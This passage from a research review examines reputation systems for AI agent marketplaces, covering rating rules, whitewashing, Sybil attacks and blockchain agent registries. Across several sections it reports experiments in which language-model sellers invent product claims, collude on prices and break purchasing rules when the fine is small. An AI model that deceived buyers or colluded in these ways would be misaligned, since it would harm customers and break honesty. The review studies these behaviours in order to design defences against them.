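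A recency-weighted average responds faster to a bad round, but the effect also fades faster. If the latest round counts for 30% of the score, a bad round's weight falls to about 5% after five more rounds, so a liar's score can soon recover. The change detector is slower to respond because it does nothing until enough excess complaints accumulate. If excess complaints add 9 percentage points each round and the threshold is 30, the penalty arrives in the fourth round.

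A five-round experiment puts a slow detector at a disadvantage. It is also too short for sellers to build the long record that makes the Beta rule too lenient, so the ranking could change over a longer period. When the tolerance is removed, CARP falls from the best result for honest sellers to the worst. The paper doesn't test the Beta rule or the recency-weighted average with a similar tolerance, which might have protected honest sellers just as well.

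### Lying just below the tolerance

A tolerance for complaints also leaves room for some lies. If a seller reaches every buyer and keeps its complaint rate exactly at τ, the fraction of false claims it can get away with is

f* = m × p_false / (p_det − p_false),

where m is how far τ lies above p_false, as a share of p_false. With 5% false complaints, 60% detection and a margin of 25%, this is about 2.3%, the figure that Yang and colleagues report for their base setting. If false complaints rise to 20%, the platform has to raise the tolerance to 25%, and the seller can get away with 12.5%.

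Yang and colleagues told language-model merchants that the platform forgives a small rate of complaints and that they should stay just below it, without giving the exact rate. The models were much worse at this than a perfect calculator would be. They overshot, with fabrication rates of 47% to 77%, and lost reputation. On a scale where 1 means that every buyer relied on a false claim, they caused harm of 0.24 to 0.35 under CARP. The Beta rule and the recency-weighted average limited harm about as well, but harm under the change detector was 0.52 to 0.71. A better model might find the limit, but the formula would still cap what it could gain without a penalty.

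That cap doesn't apply to a seller that is about to leave the market and has no reputation left to protect. The rule also fails when complaints contain no information. Customers can't detect the kind of overcharging Erlei and Meub studied, so p_det would be close to zero in that case.

### What changed the merchants' behaviour

CARP can protect buyers even if liars never change, because fewer buyers choose a seller with a low rating. Whether it also deters lying is a separate matter. To find out, Yang and colleagues ran markets of 30 merchants for six rounds under four conditions:

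| Condition | Penalty for complaints | Note added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Neutral |
| C | Yes | Neutral |
| D | Yes | SPARC |

SPARC is a short note that the software adds after a merchant's score falls. It attributes the fall to whatever the merchant changed in its last listing and includes the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round." It does not mention honesty or any particular claim. The neutral note is the same length but only asks the merchant to review its wording and organisation. Merchants in conditions B and C received the neutral note in exactly the rounds when the matching merchant in D received SPARC, so the comparison controls for the number and timing of the notes.

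In every condition, merchants saw their own star rating and sales each round. The prompt stated that sales depended on reputation, but merchants had to discover for themselves that false claims could lower it.

The penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote: fabrication was about the same in C as in B. The neutral note also made almost no difference, with fabrication in B within 4 percentage points of A. With both the penalty and SPARC, fabrication was 57 and 62 points lower than in B for Gemma and Llama, the two heaviest fabricators, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two models.

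These results come from a version of SPARC with memory, in which a reminder stays in the prompt for the rest of the run after a merchant's score first drops. Without the reminder, merchants removed false claims when their score dropped and put them back once it recovered. With the reminder, fabrication settled at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma.

### An incentive or an instruction?

Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants were acting in their own interest. They point out that SPARC appears only after a real loss and contains no request for honesty. They also had GPT-4.1 mini classify the merchants' written reasoning. Merchants attributed a fall in their score to one of their own claims in 62% to 80% of this reasoning under the penalty with SPARC, and in almost none of it when lying carried no penalty.

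But SPARC tells the merchant what caused the fall in its score and orders it to undo the change, so it is unsurprising that the merchant gives this as its reason. The experiment doesn't include merchants that received SPARC without a real fall in their score. If such merchants had also removed claims, obedience would explain the effect. The reminder also states that reversing the change restored the merchant's sales, so the merchant doesn't have to learn this from experience.

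Two other versions of the note also suggest that merchants were obeying it. Merchants became honest when the note spelled out the honesty rule or appeared every round, even where lying carried no penalty. Yang and colleagues rejected these versions because they wanted to study reactions to a penalty, but a platform that only wants accurate listings might prefer them. It isn't clear why an honesty rule worked here when similar instructions had failed under competitive pressure. In another test, the prompt included a rule every round about how unsupported claims lead to complaints and lost sales. Under the penalty, fabrication stayed near 50% with this rule, compared with 6% to 31% with SPARC.

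Other experiments show that some models respond to a penalty without being told how to respond. In a bargaining game by Zaman and colleagues, two agents divided 100 tokens in proportion to the values they reported, and the prompt stated the expected penalty for a false report. When that penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain by lying, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama-3.3-70B barely changed. It is therefore more likely that Llama responded strongly to SPARC because it was following instructions than because it was weighing the penalty. Newer reasoning models might connect a falling score with a false claim by themselves, but Yang and colleagues tested only older models.

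Stating the penalty for a violation can also make violations more common. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave purchasing agents a rule requiring certified suppliers, which cost at least $2,400 more than the cheapest alternative. Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule every time when the prompt mentioned no fine, but only 34% of the time when it mentioned an unlikely fine of $2,400. When the prompt mentioned a likely fine of $7,200, the model again followed the rule every time. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash followed the rule every time with or without the small fine. A platform that announces a mild rating penalty could therefore encourage some models to lie and have no effect on others.

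Punishment without an explanation has mostly had little effect on agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting players of a public goods game punish each other raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20 but slightly lowered those of LLM agents. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), most agents that received a sanction soon offended again, though this evidence is weakened by the fact that 54 of the 57 sanctions went to a single agent that had been instructed in its profile to create conflict. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a related result for rewards. Models didn't write better when offered outcomes they had seemed to prefer in earlier choices.

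Enforcement had a large effect in a study of price collusion, but there too it came with messages to the agents. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which two firms decide how much to produce. A written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. Sanctions combined with notices every round cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, but the design can't separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the notices.

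In a real marketplace, the seller's principal controls the agent's prompt. A platform can send the agent a warning when its rating falls, but the principal's software can filter out the warning, or the principal can tell the agent to ignore it. Deterrence therefore depends on whether the principal cares about the lost sales. If it does, it can change the agent's instructions, choose another model or retrain the one it has.

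Retraining a model to sell more can make it less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred, with no penalty for false claims. Misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4% of pitches for Qwen3-8B and from 2.3% to 2.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the prompt told both models to stay truthful. A rating penalty that made false claims unprofitable might push training in the other direction. Yang and colleagues' experiment couldn't test this, because nobody retrained the merchants or rewrote their instructions after they lost sales.

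## What happens when an agent can change its identity?

A bad rating deters cheating only if it stays attached to the seller. A seller that can open new accounts for free can cheat, abandon the old name and start again with a clean record, which is known as whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that, to protect itself, a community has to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody wants to become one again.

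### The price of being new

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 10 points. If everyone trusts new identities immediately, a player that cheats gets 3 now and, if another round follows, returns as a trusted newcomer with a future worth 10. Its expected total is 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, one point more than honesty earns. A player that cheats and restarts every round expects 15. Raising the continuation probability never makes honesty the better choice, because cheating gains a point now and loses none later.

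Now suppose each newcomer first faces n rounds of mutual defection, worth 1 point each, before others cooperate with it. A new identity is then worth 5 + 5(0.8)ⁿ, so cheating once and restarting brings

3 + 0.8 × [5 + 5(0.8)ⁿ] = 7 + 4(0.8)ⁿ.

For an agent to stay honest, cheating must bring at most 10. One round of distrust leaves it at 10.2, which is slightly too high, but two rounds lower it to 9.56.

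If the distrust works, nobody cheats and restarts, so only genuine newcomers are distrusted. Each expects 8.2 points instead of 10. The partners they meet in the rounds when they are distrusted together lose another 1.8 points, because they get 1 point instead of 2.

Friedman and Resnick found an arrangement that loses fewer points, which they call paying dues. The newcomer cooperates in its first round while the established player defects. One such round is enough to deter cheating, since cheating and restarting then brings 3 + 0.8 × (0 + 0.8 × 10) = 9.4, less than the 10 from continued cooperation. The newcomer gives up 2 points and the established player gains 1, so together they lose 1 point, compared with 3.6 under mutual defection. (Friedman and Resnick's game has the same payoffs, with one point subtracted from each.)

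In a market, new sellers might pay their dues by charging lower prices. A discount wastes less than a trial period that limits newcomers to small trades, because the buyer gains what the seller gives up, while the limit prevents trades that would have benefited both sides.

A community could avoid requiring dues by threatening to stop all cooperation after any defection. Cheats couldn't escape that by changing their names, so newcomers could be trusted, but a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone. A milder rule waives the dues after any round in which nobody misbehaved. Among 1,000 players who each make a mistake 1% of the time, such a round occurs about once in 23,000. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than dues do. At a continuation probability of 0.8, the unavoidable loss is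 about 11% of the gains from cooperation.

An entry fee is a more direct form of dues. In the example, a fee worth 1.25 points would be just enough to remove the gain from restarting, and nothing would be wasted, because somebody receives the money. But if a given fee hurts rich players a hundredth as much as poor ones, a fee that deters the rich from restarting will keep the poor out.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in each community. It doesn't have to reveal the person's name, but somebody has to check that nobody gets two.

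### When people could erase their ratings

Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, tested the effect of whitewashing in an experiment with human participants. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer could send up to 10 points to a seller. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the seller decided how much to return. In one market, buyers then rated sellers, and the ratings were permanent. In a second, sellers could erase their ratings before any round and appear as new. Some participants joined late, so buyers couldn't tell real newcomers from sellers who had started over. A third market had no ratings. Each market ran in eight sessions of twelve people.

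| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average return | 61% | 36% | 16% |

Letting sellers erase their ratings removed much of the system's benefit. The differences between the first two columns are only weakly significant on some tests, and it is even less certain that erasable ratings are better than none.

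Buyers distrusted newcomers, but not enough to deter whitewashing. They sent new sellers 4.88 points on average, compared with 3.29 for sellers with one more bad rating than good. Sellers with that record therefore gained by starting over, and 86% of them did. In theory, whitewashing stops only when a newcomer fares no better than a known cheat. In this market, opportunistic sellers earned more than those who shared fairly, but they didn't when ratings were permanent.

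Nobody appears to have run this comparison with LLM agents. In every version of Lei and colleagues' market, sellers could re-enter under a new brand, and they often chose to when an interviewer suggested it. Karten and colleagues let the cheating principal replace its identities whether or not buyers could see scores. Jung and colleagues hid partners' identities from all the groups in their repeated matches and varied the number of cooperators instead.

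Erlei and Meub came closest to testing this when they shuffled experts' names, but the software did the shuffling, so experts couldn't choose to drop a bad record. An experiment modelled on Wibral's would show whether LLM sellers make that choice and how suspicious LLM buyers become of newcomers. *CoopEval* gives little reason to expect such suspicion, since its agents cooperated most readily with partners that had no history, though partners lacked a history only in the first round.

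### When a reputation is worth cashing in

So far, cheating has gained an agent one point regardless of its reputation. But in a market, clients entrust more money to an agent with a better reputation, so it can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem.

The model describes a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. Level measures how good the agent's ratings are, and maturity measures how much evidence supports them. A perfect score from three jobs attracts less business than the same score from three thousand. In the paper's simulations, an agent's business, as a fraction of the maximum, is the square root of the product of its level and maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 gets 30% of the maximum, and one with 0.9 for both gets 90%.

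Each round, the agent either continues or cashes in. If it continues, it earns a fee on its business and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it cashes in, it keeps a large part of the money clients have entrusted to it, pays to re-establish itself and restarts with almost no reputation.

In the paper's baseline, scaled so that the most trusted agent handles $1,000 of business a round, an honest agent earns a fee of 6% of the business it handles, while a cheat can keep 70%. Restarting under a new identity costs $50, and the new identity attracts $10 of business a round. In this example, the discount factor is 0.9 and reputations change so slowly that they are practically fixed. Gatta and colleagues solve this case exactly.

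An agent that handles $100 of business a round earns $6 from it, so continuing is worth $6/(1 − 0.9) = $60. Cashing in brings $70, minus the $50 restart cost, plus about $5 for the new identity's future, or about $25 in all. The table compares this agent with one that handles $1,000 a round. It also shows the effect of requiring each agent to post a stake worth 20% of its business, which it forfeits if it cheats. The calculation assumes that each dollar locked up costs the agent 3 cents a round.

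| | $100 of business a round | $1,000 of business a round |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, no stake | $60 | $600 |
| Cash in, no stake | $25 | $655 |
| Continue, 20% stake | $54 | $540 |
| Cash in, 20% stake | $5 | $455 |

Without a stake, the small agent stays honest and the large one cheats. Every extra dollar of business adds 60 cents to the value of continuing and 70 cents to the value of cashing in, so the temptation to cheat grows with the agent's reputation. The restart cost deters small agents but matters less as the business grows. In this example, cashing in becomes more profitable than continuing at about $446 of business a round, and doubling the restart cost to $100 raises that threshold to about $946.

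A better reputation doesn't always increase the temptation to steal. With a discount factor of 0.95, every dollar of business makes continuing worth $1.20, so the larger agent has more to lose than it could steal. Gatta and colleagues note that the discount factor is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often. Other things being equal, an agent that gets jobs often is therefore safer to trust than one that gets the same jobs rarely.

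The stake keeps both agents in the table honest by cutting the gain from cashing in to 50 cents per dollar of business. But it costs an honest agent a tenth of its income, because the staked money can't earn returns elsewhere. Reputation keeps the required stake fairly low. If the most trusted agent ignored the future completely, the stake would have to be about 61% of its business to deter it from cashing in.

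When locking up money is expensive, raising the stake can make cheating relatively more attractive to a busy agent. At a discount factor of 0.95 and a cost of 7.5 cents a round, keeping a dollar locked up permanently costs $1.50 in present value, while an agent that cheats forfeits only the dollar. Gatta and colleagues show that, with fixed reputations, this effect never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the cost of the stake stays below the fee. They leave open what happens outside those conditions.

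In the model, larger stakes also make honest agents spend less on quality, because the extra business from better ratings is worth less to them. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that still prevents cheating. Paying interest on the stake would also reduce the burden.

A cheat's old name can be worth more to it than a new one, even after it is caught. If each round's feedback makes up 10% of its reputation level, one theft lowers a level of 0.9 only to 0.81. In the paper's simulations, forcing cheats to restart generally left fewer situations in which cheating was worthwhile. A platform that removes proven cheats should therefore deter cheating more than one that only adds a bad rating to their records.

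These results come from a theory of perfectly calculating agents, without data on real ones. In the theory, every theft damages the thief's reputation. Oddly, in the fixed-reputation case, an honest agent has no reason to spend anything on quality because its ratings never move. The exact solution becomes less accurate as ratings respond faster. LLM agents may not calculate like this, but their principals can, and a principal can build an agent's reputation honestly and then instruct it to take the money.

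### Many identities at once

In a Sybil attack, which Douceur described in 2002, one party runs many identities at the same time. Unlike a whitewasher, who switches identities to escape a bad record, a Sybil attacker uses them together to invent a good record for itself or a bad one for a rival. Suppose real buyers have given a seller five good ratings and five bad ones. If the seller adds one good rating from each of forty accounts it controls, its share of good ratings rises from 50% to 90% without a change of name.

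Distrusting new sellers doesn't prevent this unless buyers also distrust new raters. Sybil identities can also undermine the dues that newcomers pay. Friedman and Resnick match players at random, so a newcomer normally pays its dues to a stranger. Where agents choose their partners, a principal can have its new identity pay dues to one of its established identities and keep the money. It can also build up spare identities in advance by having them trade with each other. When it ruins one identity's reputation, it switches to a spare that already looks like a veteran, so a waiting period for newcomers doesn't delay it.

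Fake identities are already common under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains such as Ethereum. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined 253 rated agents on Ethereum that had a valid registration and offered a service, and found that 81% had received feedback it flagged as coming from Sybil (fake) identities. For 61 agents, all the feedback was flagged. For the 144 with both flagged and unflagged feedback, removing the flagged ratings lowered the score by a median of 15.9 points. One possible defence, in *AgentValve* (2026), limits the influence of a group of identities to the trust that honest agents outside the group have extended to it, so adding more fake identities doesn't increase the group's influence.

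### When the name stays and the agent changes

Preventing agents from changing names would solve only part of the problem, because the agent behind a name can change too. Gatta and colleagues distinguish a protocol identity, a lasting entry in a registry, from an economic identity, the person or company that bears the consequences. ERC-8004 by itself provides only a protocol identity, in the form of a token that records which blockchain address controls the agent. The operator can replace the agent's model, instructions or memory while the name and ratings stay the same.

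How much this matters depends on what the record is for. If it is for predicting what the agent will do next, the model and its instructions matter most. Erlei and Meub's GPT-5.1 experts cheated almost always or almost never depending on one sentence in the prompt, and different models behave very differently in the same game. Once an operator changes either the model or the agent's aim, earlier deals are weak evidence about the next one.

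Changing an agent's memory can also change its conduct. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, some models cooperated far less when they could see a longer history. Replacing an agent's cryptographic key, the secret that proves a message comes from that agent, does not affect its conduct if the same operator holds the new key. But if a thief gets the key, someone else is acting under the agent's name and the old record is useless.

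Buyers usually can't see these changes. Suppose the operators of 2% of established names have just switched their agents to cheating. A buyer then faces a 2% risk of being cheated by an established seller, whether the seller's record contains 50 honest deals or 5,000.

The other purpose of a record is to give someone a reason to behave well, and the principal matters more for this than the software does. A principal that has earned a good name by choosing an honest model still has a reason to choose an honest one next time, as long as it expects enough future business. A record attached to the principal therefore still has some predictive value after the model changes. It would have more if it also showed when the model or instructions changed, because buyers could then give less weight to earlier deals.

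A change of owner breaks this link, but banning the sale of names can remove one reason for owners to stay honest. Friedman and Resnick describe two models by Tadelis. In the first, more skilled sellers can sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name weaker evidence of skill but not worthless. In the second, owners stay honest until they leave the market because they can then sell a good name privately.

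A further difficulty is that an agent without memory can't learn from a bad rating. But deterrence only requires the agent to expect that cheating now will lose business later, which its prompt can state. The principal bears any lost income, but it can respond only if it notices the loss and can trace it to the agent's behavior. If the principal runs hundreds of agents and looks only at total revenue, a sanction on one of them may change nothing.

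### Judging an agent by its model

Since the same model can run behind thousands of names, a buyer might want to know which model a new agent uses. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) suggests that showing this information to other agents can do harm. The researchers formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In another, they voted to remove members until a small group was left. In every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice.

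Some groups saw labels showing which family each agent belonged to, and others didn't. Agents gained nothing from supporting their own family, since the group succeeded or failed as a whole. Yet in groups that saw the labels, agents tended to agree with others from their own family, and the groups split along family lines. The researchers scored how closely these factions matched the families, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. With labels, the score was 0.24 to 0.53 in the election and 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game, compared with at most 0.08 without labels.

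The labels themselves caused the split. When the researchers shuffled the family names among the agents, the factions followed the false names. Arbitrary colours such as teal and coral had the same effect. On average, groups with labels needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the units of text that models process), and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

The removal game may exaggerate the effect. Agents had to pick someone to remove without any information about who deserved it, and a label is an obvious thing to go by. But agents also formed factions in the election, where they didn't have to remove anyone. Neither game gave agents individual payoffs or anything to gain by cheating, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels lead agents to lie to or exploit agents from other families.

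A family label is also a poor substitute for a reputation. Buyers can use an agent's individual record to reward or punish it for its own conduct, but a family label stays the same whether the agent is honest or cheats. If buyers judged every agent by the average conduct of its model family, each agent's own conduct would hardly affect how they treated it, which is the weakness Wolitzky found in aggregate signals.

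Agents in the unlabelled groups could still tell who had sent each message, so individual names alone did not produce the factions. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding family labels from the agents while letting the system's operator keep them to trace faults. A marketplace could do this and still show buyers each agent's own record.

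## What do existing agent marketplaces record about their agents?

Agents can already buy and sell services under public names, with payments and ratings on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read and no single company controls. Four protocols each cover part of a sale. A2A lets agents find and message each other, ERC-8004 gives them names and ratings, x402 moves money between them, and ERC-8183 holds the money until somebody approves the work. (ERC numbers refer to proposed standards for the Ethereum blockchain.)

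### Names, ratings, payments and escrow

| | What it records | Who can write | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | A card with the agent's skills and contact details | The agent's operator | The agent's identity |
| ERC-8004 identity | A token that links to a description of the agent | Anyone can register; the owner edits | That the editor controls the token |
| ERC-8004 reputation | A number, labels and an optional link | Any address except the agent's owner and operators | That the rater isn't the owner or an operator |
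| ERC-8004 validation | A verdict from 0 to 100 on a piece of work | The checker the agent's owner chose | That the verdict comes from that checker |
| x402 | Payer, recipient and amount | The payer signs; a third party submits | The payer's signature and the payment |
| ERC-8183 | The parties, job description, price, deadline and outcome | Client, provider and evaluator, each at set stages | Who is acting, and at which stage |

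Google's A2A, which more than 100 technology companies support according to *AgentValve*, handles messages and the progress of tasks but keeps no record of past conduct. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) describes A2A as operating within organisations and assuming that the two agents trust each other. It proposes a standard that would let strangers deal with each other too.

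An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer. It links to a file with the agent's name, a description of what it does and the addresses where others can reach it. The software doesn't check whether the description is true or the service exists.

A rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and an optional link to a file that can contain proof of payment. Raters can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible, and anyone can reply to it. Earlier drafts of Ethereum's *erc 8004* required an agent that accepted a task to sign a permission for that client to rate it, and required scores to be between 0 and 100. The contracts now in use have neither rule. Without the permission requirement, people who have never dealt with a seller can praise or slander it. But the requirement also had a drawback, because a seller could withhold permission from customers it planned to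 cheat.

The validation registry would store verdicts from independent checkers, who might repeat an agent's work or verify a cryptographic proof of it. Because the agent's owner picks the checker, buyers would still have to decide whether to trust it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working version of this registry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base as of 13 May 2026.

x402, launched in May 2025, builds payment into an ordinary web request. The buyer's software asks for a resource, the server replies with a price, and the buyer repeats the request with a signed payment attached. A third party checks the payment and settles it on the blockchain, usually in USDC, a digital dollar. The ledger then shows who paid whom and how much, but not what the buyer ordered or whether it arrived.

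*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adds an escrow. The client names a provider, an evaluator and a deadline, and deposits the payment. The provider then submits a reference to the finished work. If the evaluator approves the work, the provider gets the money. If the evaluator rejects it, or the deadline passes first, the client can get the money back.

Crapis and colleagues argue that this protects providers, because a client can't withdraw its money on its own once the provider has submitted the work. But they also allow the client to be the evaluator, and such a client can avoid paying by rejecting good work or letting the deadline pass. ERC-8183 is still a draft, but the developer kit in Docs.rs' *erc8183 0.5.0* already lists a contract on the Monad blockchain.

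### One job, from search to rating

Suppose a buying agent wants a document translated for $5.

1. The buyer searches the identity registry for translators and reads their ratings. A seller that cheated yesterday can appear here under a new token, and some of its ratings may come from its own wallets.
2. The two agents agree on the job through A2A. The seller can make false claims at this point, and the messages don't go on the ledger.
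3. The buyer opens an ERC-8183 job and deposits $5.
4. The seller submits the translation and the evaluator approves or rejects it. A careless or dishonest evaluator can create a false record, because the contract doesn't check the work.
5. The buyer may rate the seller, and so may anyone else. Crapis and colleagues recommend turning each outcome into an ERC-8004 rating but don't require it, so a cheated buyer may leave no warning for the next one.

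A seller can also hire itself from a second wallet, so even a rating with genuine proof of payment may come from the seller.

Very small purchases are unlikely to use an escrow. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators' fees and minimums, such as $1, are far larger than a typical x402 payment of one cent. Buyers who pay up front have little recourse besides leaving a bad rating.

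Even genuine payments are hard to match to ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* identified 669 ratings on Base with an x402 payment code. For 668 of them, the money went into the shared escrow of the Agent Commerce Protocol, which works much like ERC-8183. The deposits carry no job number, and the escrow pays providers at addresses that don't match the ones in ERC-8004, so an outsider can't confirm from the payment that the rater hired the agent it rated.

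### Half a million names and 160 million payments

*AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026, based on a site that tracks the registries, and over 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026, based on Coinbase figures. Neither number measures how many independent agents are at work.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers the 173,473 identities that existed on three blockchains by 13 May 2026:

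| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| With at least one rating | 5% | 5% | 56% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without proof of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged for shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
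| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of these identities, or 7%, had a valid file that listed a service, and a listed service may not work. Registration is easy to automate. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 identities, almost half of that chain's total. On BNB Smart Chain, 85% of the agents with a usable description use one of two template texts.

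Identities registered in bulk may belong to more than one operator. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses. An agent can also register on several blockchains and be counted several times.

Payments don't give a reliable count of agents either, since one program can make thousands of one-cent payments and an operator can pay itself. Of the 136,646 addresses that Ramji and colleagues found buying through x402 over 90 days, only 3,656 paid again in the next 30 days. Some of the payments may not be x402 purchases, because other pre-signed USDC transfers look the same on the ledger.

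### Who writes the ratings

Only about 7% of Base's agents would have any ratings without the flagged raters. With them, more than half do, which is why Base seems to be the exception in the table.

The researchers flagged raters whose wallets received their first funds from the same source. A platform that funds its users' wallets would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove fraud. But in the largest groups, raters also moved from agent to agent, repeating the same scores and labels. One address on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

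Some ratings have little to do with the agent. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows that agent 9382 on Ethereum received a privacy score of 100, with the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." Quicknode lists the same score and comment for agent 1380 on Base, posted a day earlier.

Automated ratings can be useful, though. On the Celo blockchain, Quicknode lists a score of 25 that a program gave an agent after testing its links and finding them all dead. The agent had earned 25 points for a well-formed registration file, which apparently accounted for its whole score.

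A rating without proof of payment may also be honest, because the proof is optional and some services may be free. But during the study period, only 6.2% of the raters on Base had made the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses. Most of the others had probably never bought anything through x402.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) reports that 95% of agents on Ethereum had no clients on record by 9 June 2026. Almost nine in ten of the rest had exactly one. Most of the feedback came from ordinary wallets, and registered agents rarely rated each other. Programs can also operate ordinary wallets, so the ratings were not necessarily written by people.

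People rarely seem to correct their ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 ratings from 197 addresses, and nobody had withdrawn any of them when the snapshot was taken.

### What the scores can predict

ERC-8004 lets raters choose their own labels and scales, and it doesn't define an overall score. On Ethereum, the label "review" covers both ratings out of 5 and ratings out of 100, so the raw values for an agent rated 5 out of 5 and 95 out of 100 would average 50. On Base, hundreds of entries record revenue, with values up to about 5,000.

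Because the contracts no longer limit scores to 100, a single rating can also move a plain average to almost any value. The most-rated agent in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The median cost of posting a rating ranges from about a quarter of a cent on Base to 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

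The ERC-8004 specification includes a warning against averaging everyone's ratings, and its summary function requires a list of raters to include. Buyers therefore have to know which raters to trust. ERC-8004 leaves this problem to outside services such as Quicknode, which has its own reputation formula, so the same agent may score well on one site and poorly on another.

There is little evidence yet that the scores reflect how well agents perform. If they did, an agent registered on several blockchains should get similar scores on each, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no significant correlation between the scores, though different labels and scales could hide one. OB-David found that more active agents on Ethereum had better reputations after statistical adjustment. However, activity is a poor measure of quality, and OB-David acknowledges that busier agents probably have better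 reputations because they have more chances to receive feedback.

Most sellers don't yet have much business to lose either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that the median agent on Base earned $0.70, counting only payments that could be attributed to a single agent. The paper notes that this is 259 times the cost of a false rating there. But the ratio doesn't show that manipulation is profitable, because an agent's past income isn't what an attacker would gain by changing its score. The low income matters more for deterrence, since a seller that has earned 70 cents has little reason to fear even an accurate bad rating.

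Ramji and colleagues describe the x402 Bazaar as a curated list of vetted providers. Curation keeps out fake identities, but it depends on the curator's judgement and on how many services the curator can review. Some rankings count payments or customers. These counts measure popularity, and a seller can raise its rank by paying itself.

None of these studies offers evidence that ratings have made agents more honest. They measure names, payments and feedback, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* leaves the consequences of manipulated scores to future work. To detect an effect, researchers would need to know what sellers promised and delivered, and compare similar sellers with and without visible ratings. ERC-8004 doesn't require raters to record what was promised or what was delivered. ERC-8183 comes closer because each job has a description and an evaluator's verdict, but someone would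 still have to check whether the verdicts were right.

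## What infrastructure would make agent reputations reliable?

On the ERC-8004 registries, one operator can hold thousands of names, replace the agent behind any of them and rate itself. A better scoring formula can't fix this alone, because every formula relies on knowing who sold, who rated and what arrived. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, that a reputation system for agents needs to resist fake identities. It also needs to encourage criticism, because language models that summarise reports tend to overweight praise. They found no deployed system that does both.

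### An accountable principal

If a platform bans a dishonest agent without knowing who runs it, that person or company can bring it back under another name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which it compares to a car's number plate. Somebody checks the identity of a person or company and links that identity to the agent or its actions.

Binding also helps a platform discount fake ratings. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. In the earlier example of a Sybil attack, forty ratings from a seller's own accounts raised its share of good ratings from 50% to 90%. A platform that knows who controls those accounts can discard their ratings.

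The principal's name can stay private. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when someone needs redress, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. That intermediary would be an obvious target for hackers, and somebody would have to decide who may request names.

Agents also lack a widely trusted organisation to issue their identities. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards are mature, but decentralised systems cannot reliably tell everyone when a credential is no longer valid, so they use credentials that expire quickly. This is inconvenient for agents that run for months. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether agent identity schemes will work at scale. The closest controlled evidence is Wibral's experiment with erasable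 ratings, which tested people rather than agents.

### One account each, without a name

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a modern version of Friedman and Resnick's once-per-person identifier. It could work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, and issues one.
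2. The person's device combines a secret in the credential with the marketplace's name to produce a pseudonym. The same marketplace always gets the same pseudonym, and other marketplaces get unrelated ones.
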